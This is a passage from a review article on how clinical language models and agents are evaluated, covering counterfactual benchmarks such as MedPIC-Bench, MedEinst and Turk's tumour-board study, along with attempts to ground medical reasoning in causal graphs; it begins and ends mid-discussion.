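As lactate rose, HCT-RL's treatment intensity increased steadily to about 10% above its starting point. MedDT's fell to about 15% below its starting point at moderate and high lactate levels, then partly recovered at the highest levels. The paper's summary describes the fall as a cut in vasopressors, but the intensity formula combines vasopressors and fluids, so some or all of the fall could have come from fluids.

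Another part of the audit tests only vasopressor dosing. Ren and Liao lowered the blood pressure in patients' records, either by itself or together with a faster heart rate and rising lactate. The combination signals a sicker patient and should lead to a steeper increase in the dose. HCT-RL's increase was steeper, while MedDT's was almost the same in both cases. When they ran both models on newer records from the same hospital without retraining them, MedDT's doses were lower for the sicker version of the patient.

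Their explanation is that doctors sometimes stop aggressive treatment when a patient is dying and the goal becomes comfort. Lactate is often very high at that point, so the records contain many cases of high lactate followed by lower doses. A model that imitates the records may reduce treatment for a patient whom doctors are still trying to save. This reverses the usual confounding by indication, because the sickest patients get less treatment, which makes withdrawal look like the proper response to severe illness.

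This explanation is plausible but untested, because the records had no labels for the goal of care. Retraining MedDT without the comfort-care patients would have tested it more directly. MedDT and HCT-RL also differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference protects HCT-RL. The main lactate and blood pressure results come from a single training run of each model, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs. The altered patients are also partly artificial. A patient's lactate would rarely stay extremely high for a day while their other readings stayed unchanged, so a model's behaviour on these patients may not carry over to real ones.

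Ren and Liao regard the audit as a way to reject unsafe models, not to approve safe ones. HCT-RL increased treatment in the direction the guideline recommends, but the audit did not measure whether its doses would help patients survive.

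## Does the recommendation change when the deciding patient fact changes?

A correct answer to a single case doesn't show whether a model used the patient's details or only recalled that a drug and a warning often appear together. For example, one rule for older adults who take the painkiller tramadol calls for a lower dose when creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30 millilitres per minute. If a patient's clearance is 20, a model that compares 20 with 30 and a model that always links tramadol and kidney trouble with a lower dose both give the right answer. If the clearance is 52 and the rest of the case stays the same, only the model that makes the comparison gets it right.

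These two versions of the case form a counterfactual pair, because they differ in one fact which should change the answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model answers both versions correctly. If f(x) is the model's answer to case x, and y and y′ are the correct answers to the two versions x and x′, then

pair accuracy = (number of pairs with f(x) = y and f(x′) = y′) / (number of pairs)

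Since y and y′ differ, a model that gives the same answer to both versions fails every pair. It can still answer half of the individual questions correctly, so ordinary accuracy can hide the failure.

In Pearl's terms, editing the case is an intervention on the model's input, not on the patient. Comparing the model's answers to the original and edited cases can therefore show that a fact in the record changes the recommendation, but not that the recommended treatment works. The benchmarks below rely on a guideline or experts to judge that.

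### Rules about risky drugs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MedPIC-Bench, a set of 467 multiple-choice questions that covers the tramadol rule. The rules come from sources such as the American Geriatrics Society's Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that may be unsuitable for older people, and similar references for children and pregnancy. A language model drafted a structured version of each rule, and the team checked every field against the source. Scripts then generated the questions, and experts reviewed all of them.

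Of the questions, 284 describe a fixed case and 183 test whether the answer changes when a deciding fact changes. Those 183 questions include 89 linked pairs. Each of 28 models answered every question separately, with no hint that any were linked. An answer counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right options. The table shows eight models and the average of all 28.

| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases | Warning should apply | Warning should not apply | Both versions right |
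|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3% | 56.8% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 44.8% | 63.4% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
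| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Average of 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Every model did worse on the changed cases than on the fixed ones, by an average of 18.5 points (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 24.0). This fall isn't purely the effect of changing a fact, because the two groups of questions differ in other ways. For example, only the fixed cases include thresholds for the week of pregnancy. Pair accuracy is the better measure because the two versions in each pair have the same question and candidate drugs. On average, the models got both versions right in one pair out of five. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is about what one would expect if its success on one version were unrelated to success on the other (0.699 × 0.699 ≈ 0.49).

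The results also differ a lot between versions of the same product. Pair accuracy more than doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro but fell by nine points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. A hospital that replaces one version with the next would have to repeat the test.

### Why it is harder to withdraw a warning

On average, the 28 models were right in 57.7% of cases where the changed fact should trigger a warning, but in only 37.1% of cases where it should remove one. The same gap appeared in 25 of the models.

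The tramadol case shows how this happens. In the version Hou and colleagues print, the rule doesn't apply, because the patient, a 73-year-old man with back pain, has a clearance of 52. The question asks which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidney function, and the correct option is "None of the above". The medical model Lingshu-32B first wrote that none of the drugs needed a reduction and that "None of the above" was correct. It then wrote that patients with moderate kidney impairment need less tramadol, and chose tramadol. If the man's clearance were 20, the same remark would have led to the right answer. A model can produce the warning from the general association between tramadol and weak kidneys, but to withdraw it, the model must have learned the threshold and apply it over that association.

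Many other errors followed this pattern. When models wrongly kept a warning, they mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of responses but selected the same drugs as before in 69.8%. A clinician who checks only that the explanation cites the latest kidney result would therefore miss most of these errors. An unnecessary warning could also harm this patient, whose pain is already poorly controlled, by leading to a lower dose.

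Models were most accurate when the deciding fact was pregnancy (84.5% on average), which usually points directly to a familiar contraindication. They scored 51.5% on kidney and dose thresholds and only 30.0% on rules that depend on another medical condition. Medical training improved accuracy without closing the gap between raising and withdrawing warnings. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3 27B, scored about 22 points higher than Gemma on both tasks, so it was still 44 points worse at withdrawing warnings than at raising them.

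Part of the gap may come from the format of the test. When a warning no longer applies, the correct option is often "None of the above", and models may avoid that option. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on medical exam questions in which accuracy fell substantially after researchers replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". The answer key is also less certain when the warning no longer applies. The tramadol rule specifies what to do below 30, but the answer at 52 is inferred from the lack of any instruction for that value, and another reference might still advise caution there. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their cases leave out local guidance and clinical judgement.

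Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of the three exceptions, and it withdrew warnings slightly more often than it raised them. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 70 questions of each kind, so that small difference could be chance. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of raising warnings was 35 percentage points higher than its rate of withdrawing them, so the weakness is not a permanent feature of language models.

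### One fact that changes the diagnosis

The Einstellung effect is the tendency to stick with a familiar solution although the problem has changed. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in diagnosis, using 5,383 pairs of cases that cover 49 diseases. They started from an existing dataset of structured cases and kept those where the correct diagnosis and its closest rival had almost the same estimated probability. A language model turned each case into a patient's account, then created the second version by replacing the facts that favoured the original diagnosis with facts that favoured the rival. A pair stayed in the benchmark if at least two of three LLM judges agreed that the edited version pointed to the rival. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% acceptable.

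In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heart rate and low oxygen. A relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the original version, the patient has had one too, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the edited version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lungs. Chen and colleagues' baseline model diagnosed pneumothorax both times.

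Their main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, leaves out pairs where the model failed the original case:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs where the model correctly diagnoses the original and repeats that diagnosis for the edited version) / (pairs where the model correctly diagnoses the original)

Chen and colleagues tested 15 language models and two existing agent systems. The table shows five of the language models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. For each model, the last three columns add up to 100% of the originals it diagnosed correctly.

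| Model | Original right | Both right | Repeated the old diagnosis (Bias Trap Rate) | Switched correctly | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45% | 7% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 3% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models have stronger expectations and so are more likely to overlook contrary evidence. GPT-5 had a higher Bias Trap Rate than Claude, which seems to support this, but the two models switched to the correct diagnosis equally often and differed only in the kind of mistake they made otherwise. Lingshu-7B had the lowest Bias Trap Rate of the 15 language models, mainly because it often gave some other answer. A low rate is therefore a good result only if the share of correct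 switches is high, and that share was below a third for all five models.

The edited cases are also less clear-cut than MedPIC-Bench's. A clearance of 52 settles whether the tramadol rule applies, whereas an earlier blood clot makes an embolism more likely without excluding a collapsed lung, particularly in a smoker with a family history of one. A doctor would want a scan before choosing, but the benchmark accepts only one diagnosis. The physicians who reviewed the pairs judged whether each diagnosis was appropriate, which is a weaker condition than its being the only reasonable one. Some of the apparent stubbornness may therefore be defensible. That can hardly explain all of it, because GPT-5's explanations left out the deciding evidence altogether in more than 35% of its errors. (The same paper proposes a remedy, ECR-Agent, which belongs with the causal graphs of the next section.)

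### Edits to a cancer patient's chart

The cases so far are short and have one correct answer. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) used much longer ones, from 224 cancer patients whose treatment a tumour board (a meeting of specialists) had to decide. A typical patient file had about 80,000 characters.

Turk made five kinds of change to the files:

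- reversing a biomarker, a test result that shows whether a targeted drug is likely to work
- adding an earlier treatment that failed
- deleting every mention of a biomarker
- adding or removing an operation
- changing the stage of the cancer

Before running any model, he wrote down how each edit should change the recommendations. For example, if a breast tumour changes from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should drop trastuzumab and the other drugs that target HER2. An LLM judge gives 1 point if the model drops all of them, 0.5 if it drops only some or hedges, and 0 if nothing changes. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average over all edited cases.

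Turk compared this score with the Consensus Match Score, which measures how closely a model's recommendations for the unedited file match those of expert oncologists. It gives 60% of the weight to treatments with clear consensus, 20% to those with tacit consensus, 15% to avoiding treatments that the experts rejected, and 5% to the plausibility of extra suggestions.

| Model | Consensus Match Score | Causal Sensitivity Score | Surgery edits, file in the prompt | Surgery edits, agent with a tool |
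|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.065 | 0.235 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.070 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.170 | 0.230 |

Turk emphasises that the two scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders. The rank correlation is −0.49, where −1 would be a complete reversal. But with only six models, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance 36% of the time (p = 0.36). Turk calls the pattern descriptive.

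The correlation also depends on the surgery edits, which are the weakest part of the data. They make up 306 of the 789 scored cases, and every model scored below 0.18 on them. If the ranking uses only the scores for biomarker changes and failed treatments, the correlation is about −0.03, which is effectively zero.

Three medically trained reviewers examined 100 of the scored responses and judged the edited scenario medically incoherent in 37 of them. The reviewers saw 49 surgery edits, which accounted for 29 of the 37 incoherent scenarios. One such edit adds a potentially curative operation to the file of a patient whose cancer has already spread, although surgeons would not normally attempt it in that situation. Another deletes the entry for an operation but can leave notes elsewhere that describe the patient as "post-op". A careful model might treat either edit as a mistake in the file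 and keep its recommendation, and the scoring rule would give it 0.

Turk notes that scores stay low when only the coherent surgery edits are counted. But that leaves just 20 responses from six models, only one of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and this restriction doesn't exclude files with leftover traces of an operation. The reviewers' average score for surgery edits was close to the LLM judge's (0.09 and 0.10), but they agreed on individual responses only slightly more than expected by chance. Turk also wrote the list of edits and expected changes alone, and no oncologist had vetted it. He fixed the list in advance, so he couldn't adjust it to suit the results, but the expected changes could still be medically wrong.

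The results for the other edits are more believable. Models scored highest, from 0.58 to 0.87, when the edited file listed a treatment as having already failed. They scored between 0.33 and 0.52 when a biomarker changed, although a biomarker can determine whether a targeted drug has any chance of working. Only five files were suitable for a change of stage, which is too few to interpret.

Turk then repeated 100 of the surgery edits in an agent setup. Instead of receiving the whole file in its prompt, the model had to use a tool to open sections such as procedures, medications and laboratory results. The edit was in the underlying file, so the model would see it only if it opened the relevant section. Each of the six models opened seven or eight sections per case on average, and all six looked up procedures about equally often.

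Average scores rose with the tool for five models, though probably only four of the gains are real. GPT-5.4 mini did better with the tool in 19 cases and worse in 13, which could easily be chance, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in 34 and worse in one. The tool may not have caused the gains. Each section came back cut to 8 kilobytes, so the agent may have seen fewer of the leftover notes that contradicted the edit.

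GPT-5.4 did not improve, even though it retrieved the same sections as the others. Turk suggests that it has trouble responding to information rather than finding it. If so, better access to records would not help a medical agent built on such a model. But GPT-5.4 also had a stricter judge. Turk used GPT-5.4 to score the other five models and Claude Opus 4.7 to score GPT-5.4. When Opus scored all six models on the main test, GPT-5.4 still came last, but the gap between it and the next model shrank from 0.085 to 0.027.

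### Asking the model to find the deciding fact

In all these tests, the researchers chose which fact to change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) let the models choose. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a different option correct. Each model then rewrote the case and answered the question again.

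One successful attempt concerned the first dose of the blood thinner heparin for a 50-kilogram man. The formula in the question gives 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. The model doubled the man's weight to reach the required option, 3,000 units. In a failed attempt on a case of bowel disease, another model changed the patient from a man to a woman, which had no effect on the answer.

The models succeeded in only 228 of 900 attempts to change a case (25.3%). In 385 of the failures, the change was reasonable but the answer stayed the same, and in 175 the model changed too much. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 10.0% of its attempts to change a case. MedGemma-27B answered 87.1% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts.

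The low success rate overstates the problem somewhat. The target was always the first option that differed from the model's original answer, and for some questions no small change could make that option correct. But some successes may be false, because the model itself judged whether its rewritten case now led to the target answer. Another language model checked only whether the change was plausible, and no clinician reviewed the results.

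### Does harmless rewording change answers too?

An edit to a patient's record changes the wording as well as the facts, and models can react to wording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the first is not good evidence of gender bias.

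They object that such edits can violate the consistency condition for causal estimates. A change to the patient's gender can be written in many ways, and each could affect the model differently, so "change the patient's gender" is not a well-defined intervention.

They propose comparing each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase of the same case that changes about the same share of the words. The matching is important because longer edits disturb models more. On one triage question, a small model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. Let p be the original case, p′ the version with the targeted edit, p″ the paraphrase, and d the distance between the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. For each case, one calculates

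Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

and tests whether the average Δ is above zero. If it isn't, the targeted edit had no more effect than rewording.

Yang and colleagues applied this baseline to an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had concluded that triage advice from language models was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of those were for gender. All 5 were for emotionally expressive language, on the smaller of two models. The method can detect strong effects, because when the question was only whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers.

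A null result here is only weak evidence that gender has no effect. The medical datasets were small, and a paraphrase of a clinical case may change its meaning slightly, which makes a gender effect harder to detect above the baseline. The more sensitive versions of the test also require the model's answer probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

The objection applies most strongly to studies that treat any change of answer as an effect of the edited fact. In one such study, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence about race and sex to each question, and 20.3% of the answers changed. They did not measure how often answers changed when a question was only paraphrased. The added sentence also usually described a 45-year-old, even when the case itself described, for example, a 25-year-old woman, and such contradictions may have caused many of the changes.

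Sensitivity to wording is much less of a problem for tests that require a particular new answer. MedPIC-Bench and MedEinst mainly show that models keep their old answer when they should change it, whereas sensitivity to wording would produce more changes. It also doesn't explain why models withdraw warnings less reliably than they raise them, since random changes would not favour one direction. Wording can still spoil some pairs. But if it disturbed one answer in seven, as in the exam cases, a model that otherwise applied every rule perfectly would get about six pairs in seven right, compared with the MedPIC-Bench average of one in five.

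The Causal Sensitivity Score also specifies the correct change in advance, so its low scores withstand this objection, though incoherent edits remain a problem. Yang and colleagues use a statistical version of the direction test. They assign +1 to an edit that should push the answer one way and −1 to the opposite edit, then estimate the average shift, in which noise tends to cancel out and a real effect remains.

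### Triage advice when only the wording changes

Gourabathina and colleagues, some of whom worked on MedPerturb, compared models with doctors. Physicians and five older models, including GPT-4o, decided whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o had also rewritten the cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound uncertain or more emotional. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original wording.

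GPT-4o matched that view in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). With the more emotional wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9.

The rewriting might have changed something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewriting, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Medically relevant changes are less likely to explain these losses, since the physicians' majority view did not change. The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this stability is partly a result of how the cases were selected.

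This comparison still can't show that gender or tone caused the losses, because it includes no neutral paraphrase of the same length. A developer needs to know the cause, since training a model to ignore gender won't help if any rewording causes the same losses. The patient faces the same risk either way, because the advice may depend on how they describe their symptoms.

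## Can a causal graph keep an agent's reasoning sound?

Models often keep a recommendation after the fact behind it has changed. One proposed remedy is to tie the model's reasoning to a causal graph, which the model is either given or asked to draw. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that intervening on A would change B even if every other variable in the graph were held fixed. A missing arrow means that A has no direct effect on B. In a knowledge graph, by contrast, a link can stand for any recorded relation, such as "is indicated for" or "is associated with", and a missing link may only mean that nobody has recorded one.

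A knowledge graph might link the blood pressure drug lisinopril to hypertension, which it treats, and to dry cough, which it can cause. A causal graph shows how the drug works. Lisinopril blocks an enzyme called ACE, which dampens a hormone system that raises blood pressure. The patient's blood pressure falls, and this lowers the risk of a heart attack or stroke. An agent that has this causal pathway, and not just the knowledge graph's links, can work out that a second drug acting on the same hormone system will probably add less than one that lowers blood pressure in another way.

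### A cardiovascular graph with 257 claims

*Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) combines the two kinds of graph for heart and circulatory disease. Its graph has 117 entities, such as drugs, diseases and side effects, and 257 claims that link them. In 147 of the claims, one entity increases or decreases another. The rest include drug targets, indications, contraindications and 18 bare associations.

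An ordinary graph would store "ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure" as a line between two nodes. Mumtaz and colleagues also store each claim as a separate record with an identifier, such as ASR_0033, so a program can check exactly which claims a model cited. Each record has fields for the claim's direction, the population it applies to and the confidence in it, and can link to supporting guidelines or trials. The graph draws on 15 evidence sources. Two medical annotators reviewed its entities, a narrower check than reviewing all 257 claims.

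The test had four steps:

1. A program generated 80 patient scenarios from the graph, ten in each of eight categories, such as competing treatments, contraindications and incomplete evidence. Each scenario came with an expected treatment and the identifiers of the claims that justify it.
2. Database queries retrieved the part of the graph relevant to each scenario.
3. GPT-5.4 answered every scenario four times: with no graph, with knowledge-graph links, with the causal pathway, and with both combined. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.
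4. The model filled in fixed fields for the treatment, causal pathway, side effects, contraindications and evidence, and a program compared them with the expected answers.

Seven of the 320 responses were missing, so the team scored 313.

The main score for the pathway is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the links cited by the model that belong to the correct pathway. Recall is the share of the correct pathway's links that the model cited. F1 is low if either of them is low:

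F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an illustrative example, the correct pathway for lisinopril has four links, and the model's output includes three of them. Precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.857. The output also includes a claim that lisinopril lowers LDL cholesterol, which is not in the graph. This counts as one unsupported claim out of four but doesn't reduce precision, so output with an invented mechanism can still have a precision of 100%.

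| What the model received | Expected treatment | Pathway precision | Pathway recall | Pathway F1 | Unsupported claims | Contraindication recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.948 | – | 0.000 | – | – | 1.000 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.873 | 0.522 | 0.785 | 0.579 | 0.259 | 1.000 |
| Causal graph | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.192 | 1.000 |
| Both combined | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.886 | 0.838 | 0.114 | 0.800 |

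### Reasoning or copying?

At first sight, the combined graph made the model better at justifying treatments and worse at choosing them. Neither conclusion is safe.

The causal-graph and combined-graph prompts contain the correct pathway with its identifiers, and Mumtaz and colleagues note that a correct response can copy it word for word. A high F1 therefore shows that the model can find and repeat the relevant lines. Without a graph, the model has no identifiers to cite, so its recall is zero even if it explains the mechanism perfectly in ordinary words.

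The knowledge-graph result is odd because the model cited 78.5% of the correct links, even though that prompt is supposed to leave out the chain of mechanisms. The model is very unlikely to have guessed the identifiers, so many of the correct links were probably in the prompt.

The scores are also less independent than they look. With the causal graph, precision, recall and F1 all equal treatment accuracy, 0.808, and the rate of unsupported claims is the remainder, 0.192. With the combined graph, recall again equals treatment accuracy, and the rate of unsupported claims is again the remainder. The simplest explanation is that the model reproduced the whole pathway whenever it chose the expected treatment, and scored nothing for the pathway whenever it didn't. The averages aren't enough to confirm this for each case, but the match would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

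The model did best without a graph only because of its answers in the incomplete-evidence category. With the combined graph, it missed the expected treatment in 9 of 79 cases. Judging from the published rates, these were the nine scored responses in that category, so it made no mistakes elsewhere. In all nine, it recognised that the evidence was insufficient, which is what the scenarios were meant to test. Without a graph, the model recognised this too, but it still named the expected treatment in at least six out of ten such cases. Mumtaz and colleagues leave open whether "insufficient evidence" should count as a correct decision, but if it did, the combined graph would come first.

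A more informative test would reverse or delete one link in the prompt's graph and check whether the model changes the treatment. The two prompts would form a counterfactual pair in which the graph changes instead of the patient. Clinicians could also judge the mechanisms the model describes in its own words, so that answers without a graph could be scored the same way.

### The missing contraindications

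The combined graph did worst on contraindications, where the model named the expected one in eight of ten scenarios. In both failures it correctly recommended amlodipine but left the contraindication field empty. The expected answer was "pregnancy", and the prompt contained this information. Mumtaz and colleagues think the model listed contraindications only for the drug it had chosen, whereas the expected answers also included those that ruled out alternatives such as ACE inhibitors.

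This is plausible, and two failures are too few to show that the graph caused them. But the failures could still matter in a working system, because a later program that relied on that field to block ACE inhibitors for this patient would receive no warning.

The perfect score without a graph suggests that GPT-5.4 already knew these contraindications. It is also weak evidence of how well the model would do the harder task in MedPIC-Bench, withdrawing a warning that no longer applies. Recall does not count false warnings, so a model that listed pregnancy for every patient would find all the cases where pregnancy mattered.

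### When the model proposes the arrows

Mumtaz and colleagues built their graph before the test began. In *DocCHA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the language model draws a new graph for each patient. The system first asks about symptoms and then about medical history. It then links these findings to a diagnosis, and each link is the model's own claim that one item contributes to another or comes before it. The system scores the whole graph:

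confidence = 0.4 × coherence + 0.3 × database support + 0.3 × entailment

Coherence is another language model's estimate of how well the statements fit together. Database support is the share of links that appear in medical databases. Entailment is a classifier's estimate of whether one statement follows from another. If the total is below a threshold, the system finds the weakest link and turns it into a question for the patient, such as which symptom came first.

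Only the database term compares the links with recorded medical knowledge. It is a soft constraint, because a graph with no support in the databases can still score 0.7 if its statements fit together well. A match in a database doesn't prove causation, because the databases also record relations that aren't causal. Liu and colleagues found that diagnoses were most accurate when coherence had the largest weight, and that relying too heavily on the databases made results worse. But a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the links leading to it are true.

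The arrows in DocCHA also run from findings to diagnoses. In the paper's example, a toddler's repeated fever leads to "viral infection". In a causal graph in Pearl's sense, the arrow would run the other way, because the infection causes the fever. An agent that read DocCHA's graph as causal would conclude that lowering the fever cures the infection. The graph shows how findings support a diagnosis, which can help a doctor follow the reasoning.

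Liu and colleagues tested DocCHA on 220 cases from two collections of Chinese medical dialogues, with a language model playing the patient. GPT-4o alone diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly in one collection and 90.0% in the other. DocCHA raised this to 95.9% and 94.1%, or 94.3% and 92.7% without its graph stage. The graph added about 1.5 points, which is one or two patients in each collection. Conversations were also slightly longer with the graph (7.1 turns against about 6.5), so the extra questions may account for the gain. The graph would still be useful in that case, but the gain would not show that the model had reasoned causally.

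### ECR-Agent

Chen and colleagues built ECR-Agent to do better on MedEinst, their test of whether a model changes its diagnosis when the deciding evidence changes. The agent uses the open model Qwen3-32B, which first proposes five diagnoses. In a separate step, it lists the patient's findings and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned.

For each diagnosis, the agent starts from a stored graph of the illness and searches medical databases for evidence that would distinguish it from its rivals. Qwen3-32B then labels the links, for example as a match between a finding and the evidence, or as evidence that rules out a disease. Next, the agent works backwards and asks what the case should contain if the patient had the disease. If an expected finding is missing, it rereads the case, and if it still can't find it, it adds a penalty. Each diagnosis d receives a score:

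S(d) = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing findings

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of link counts. The model makes the final choice after receiving the scores, its initial judgments and similar past cases.

The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| System | Original right | Both versions right | Repeated the old diagnosis | Switched correctly after a correct original |
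|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40% | 12% | 43% | 29% |
| With graph reasoning | 55% | 20% | 38% | 36% |
| With graph reasoning and past cases | 69% | 24% | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5 alone | 54% | 16% | 52% | 29% |

The full agent doubled the share of pairs that Qwen3-32B got right and beat GPT-5. Most of the gain came from diagnosing more of the original cases correctly. When the original diagnosis was right, graph reasoning raised the chance of switching correctly only from 29% to 36%, and adding past cases did not raise it further.

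The past cases also gave the agent an advantage over the other models. It had practised on 853 training cases from the same dataset as the test cases, with GPT-5 correcting its reasoning up to three times per case. The graph reasoning didn't need this practice, but it came together with the literature search and the structured list of findings, so nobody knows how much the graph contributed. Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because two other multi-agent systems built on Qwen3-32B got fewer pairs right than Qwen3-32B did by itself.

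Chen and colleagues match their steps to Pearl's three levels, calling the search for new evidence "intervention" and the check for missing findings "counterfactual". But neither step estimates the effect of a treatment. Looking up a fact changes nothing in the patient, and predicting which symptoms a disease should produce is not the same as estimating what would have happened without the disease.

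The printed example shows how a graph can lead to the expected answer through false links. The patient is the young smoker with chest pain whose earlier collapsed lung the benchmark replaced with a blood clot. ECR-Agent correctly switches to pulmonary embolism, but its graph has three faults:

- It treats the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, which it doesn't.
- It credits the collapsed lung with a match for the patient's own history of one, although only a relative has had one in the edited case.
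- It penalises the collapsed lung because no scan confirms it, but gives the embolism no such penalty, although a doctor would want a scan for that too.

A doctor could spot these errors quickly because the graph breaks a fluent argument into separate claims. This is the main benefit of a graph whose links come from the model, though the graph can also show which question to ask next. It does not supply independent evidence, however. If the model is wrong about a disease, it will probably draw a false arrow, and the scoring formula will count it.

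Graphs drawn by people also depend on judgement. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) points out that experts normally specify the causal structure. But experts can publish their graph before a patient arrives, and other experts can dispute it. An agent that draws its graph during the consultation may fit the arrows to the diagnosis it already favours.

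### How one arrow changes an estimate

A wrong arrow does more damage when an agent uses the graph to estimate a treatment's effect. CATE-B, a tool for analysts described in *Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot* (2025), first finds the causal graphs that fit a dataset equally well. These graphs link the same variables but differ in the direction of some arrows, so a language model searches scientific evidence to settle those directions. The tool then uses the resulting graph to choose the variables for the adjustment formula and calculates the effect.

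Suppose an arrow connects a blood pressure reading in the dataset to a drug. If doctors took the reading before treatment and used it to decide who needed the drug, the arrow runs from blood pressure to the drug, and the analyst should adjust for blood pressure. If they took it after treatment, the arrow runs from the drug to blood pressure, and adjusting for it would hide the benefit the drug brings by lowering blood pressure. CATE-B accounts for uncertainty about the arrows when choosing what to adjust for.

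### How large is the effect in this patient?

Even a perfect causal graph of general mechanisms doesn't show how large a treatment's effect will be in a particular patient. A drug might reduce the risk of a heart attack by a fifth and cause serious harm in 2% of patients. It would lower a 30% risk of a heart attack by 6 percentage points, three times the risk of harm, but a 5% risk by only 1 point, half the risk of harm. The same arrows apply to both patients, but if a heart attack and the drug's harm are equally serious, only the patient with the 30% risk should take the drug.

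The missing quantity is the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the treatment, and x stands for the patient's recorded characteristics. The expression is an average over similar patients, so it still doesn't show what would happen to this patient.

Language models are a poor source for such numbers. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) presents a benchmark in which language models estimate the strength of each arrow in simple causal models, and it warns against using their answers for real clinical decisions. Giving the model data is not enough. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou et al., 2026) compared five levels of support on non-medical data. The model's estimates did not correlate with the true effects when it had only a prompt, a small sample of the data and a path to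 the full file. A full workflow, in which the model ran statistical code in fixed stages, gave the most accurate estimates and the most reliable measures of uncertainty.

Chou et al. also had to guard against models answering from memory. One of their tests used a famous dataset whose correct answer, $1,794, appears widely in the literature, so a model could recite the figure without estimating anything. A model could likewise recite the published result of a well-known drug trial.

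*Personalized comfort settings in positive airway pressure machines* shows how a patient-level estimator works. It concerns the settings of breathing machines and whether patients keep using them. One model predicts how likely a patient was to receive a given setting, and a second predicts the outcome from the patient's characteristics alone. The method subtracts both predictions from what actually happened and compares what is left. For a single treatment T, the idea is roughly

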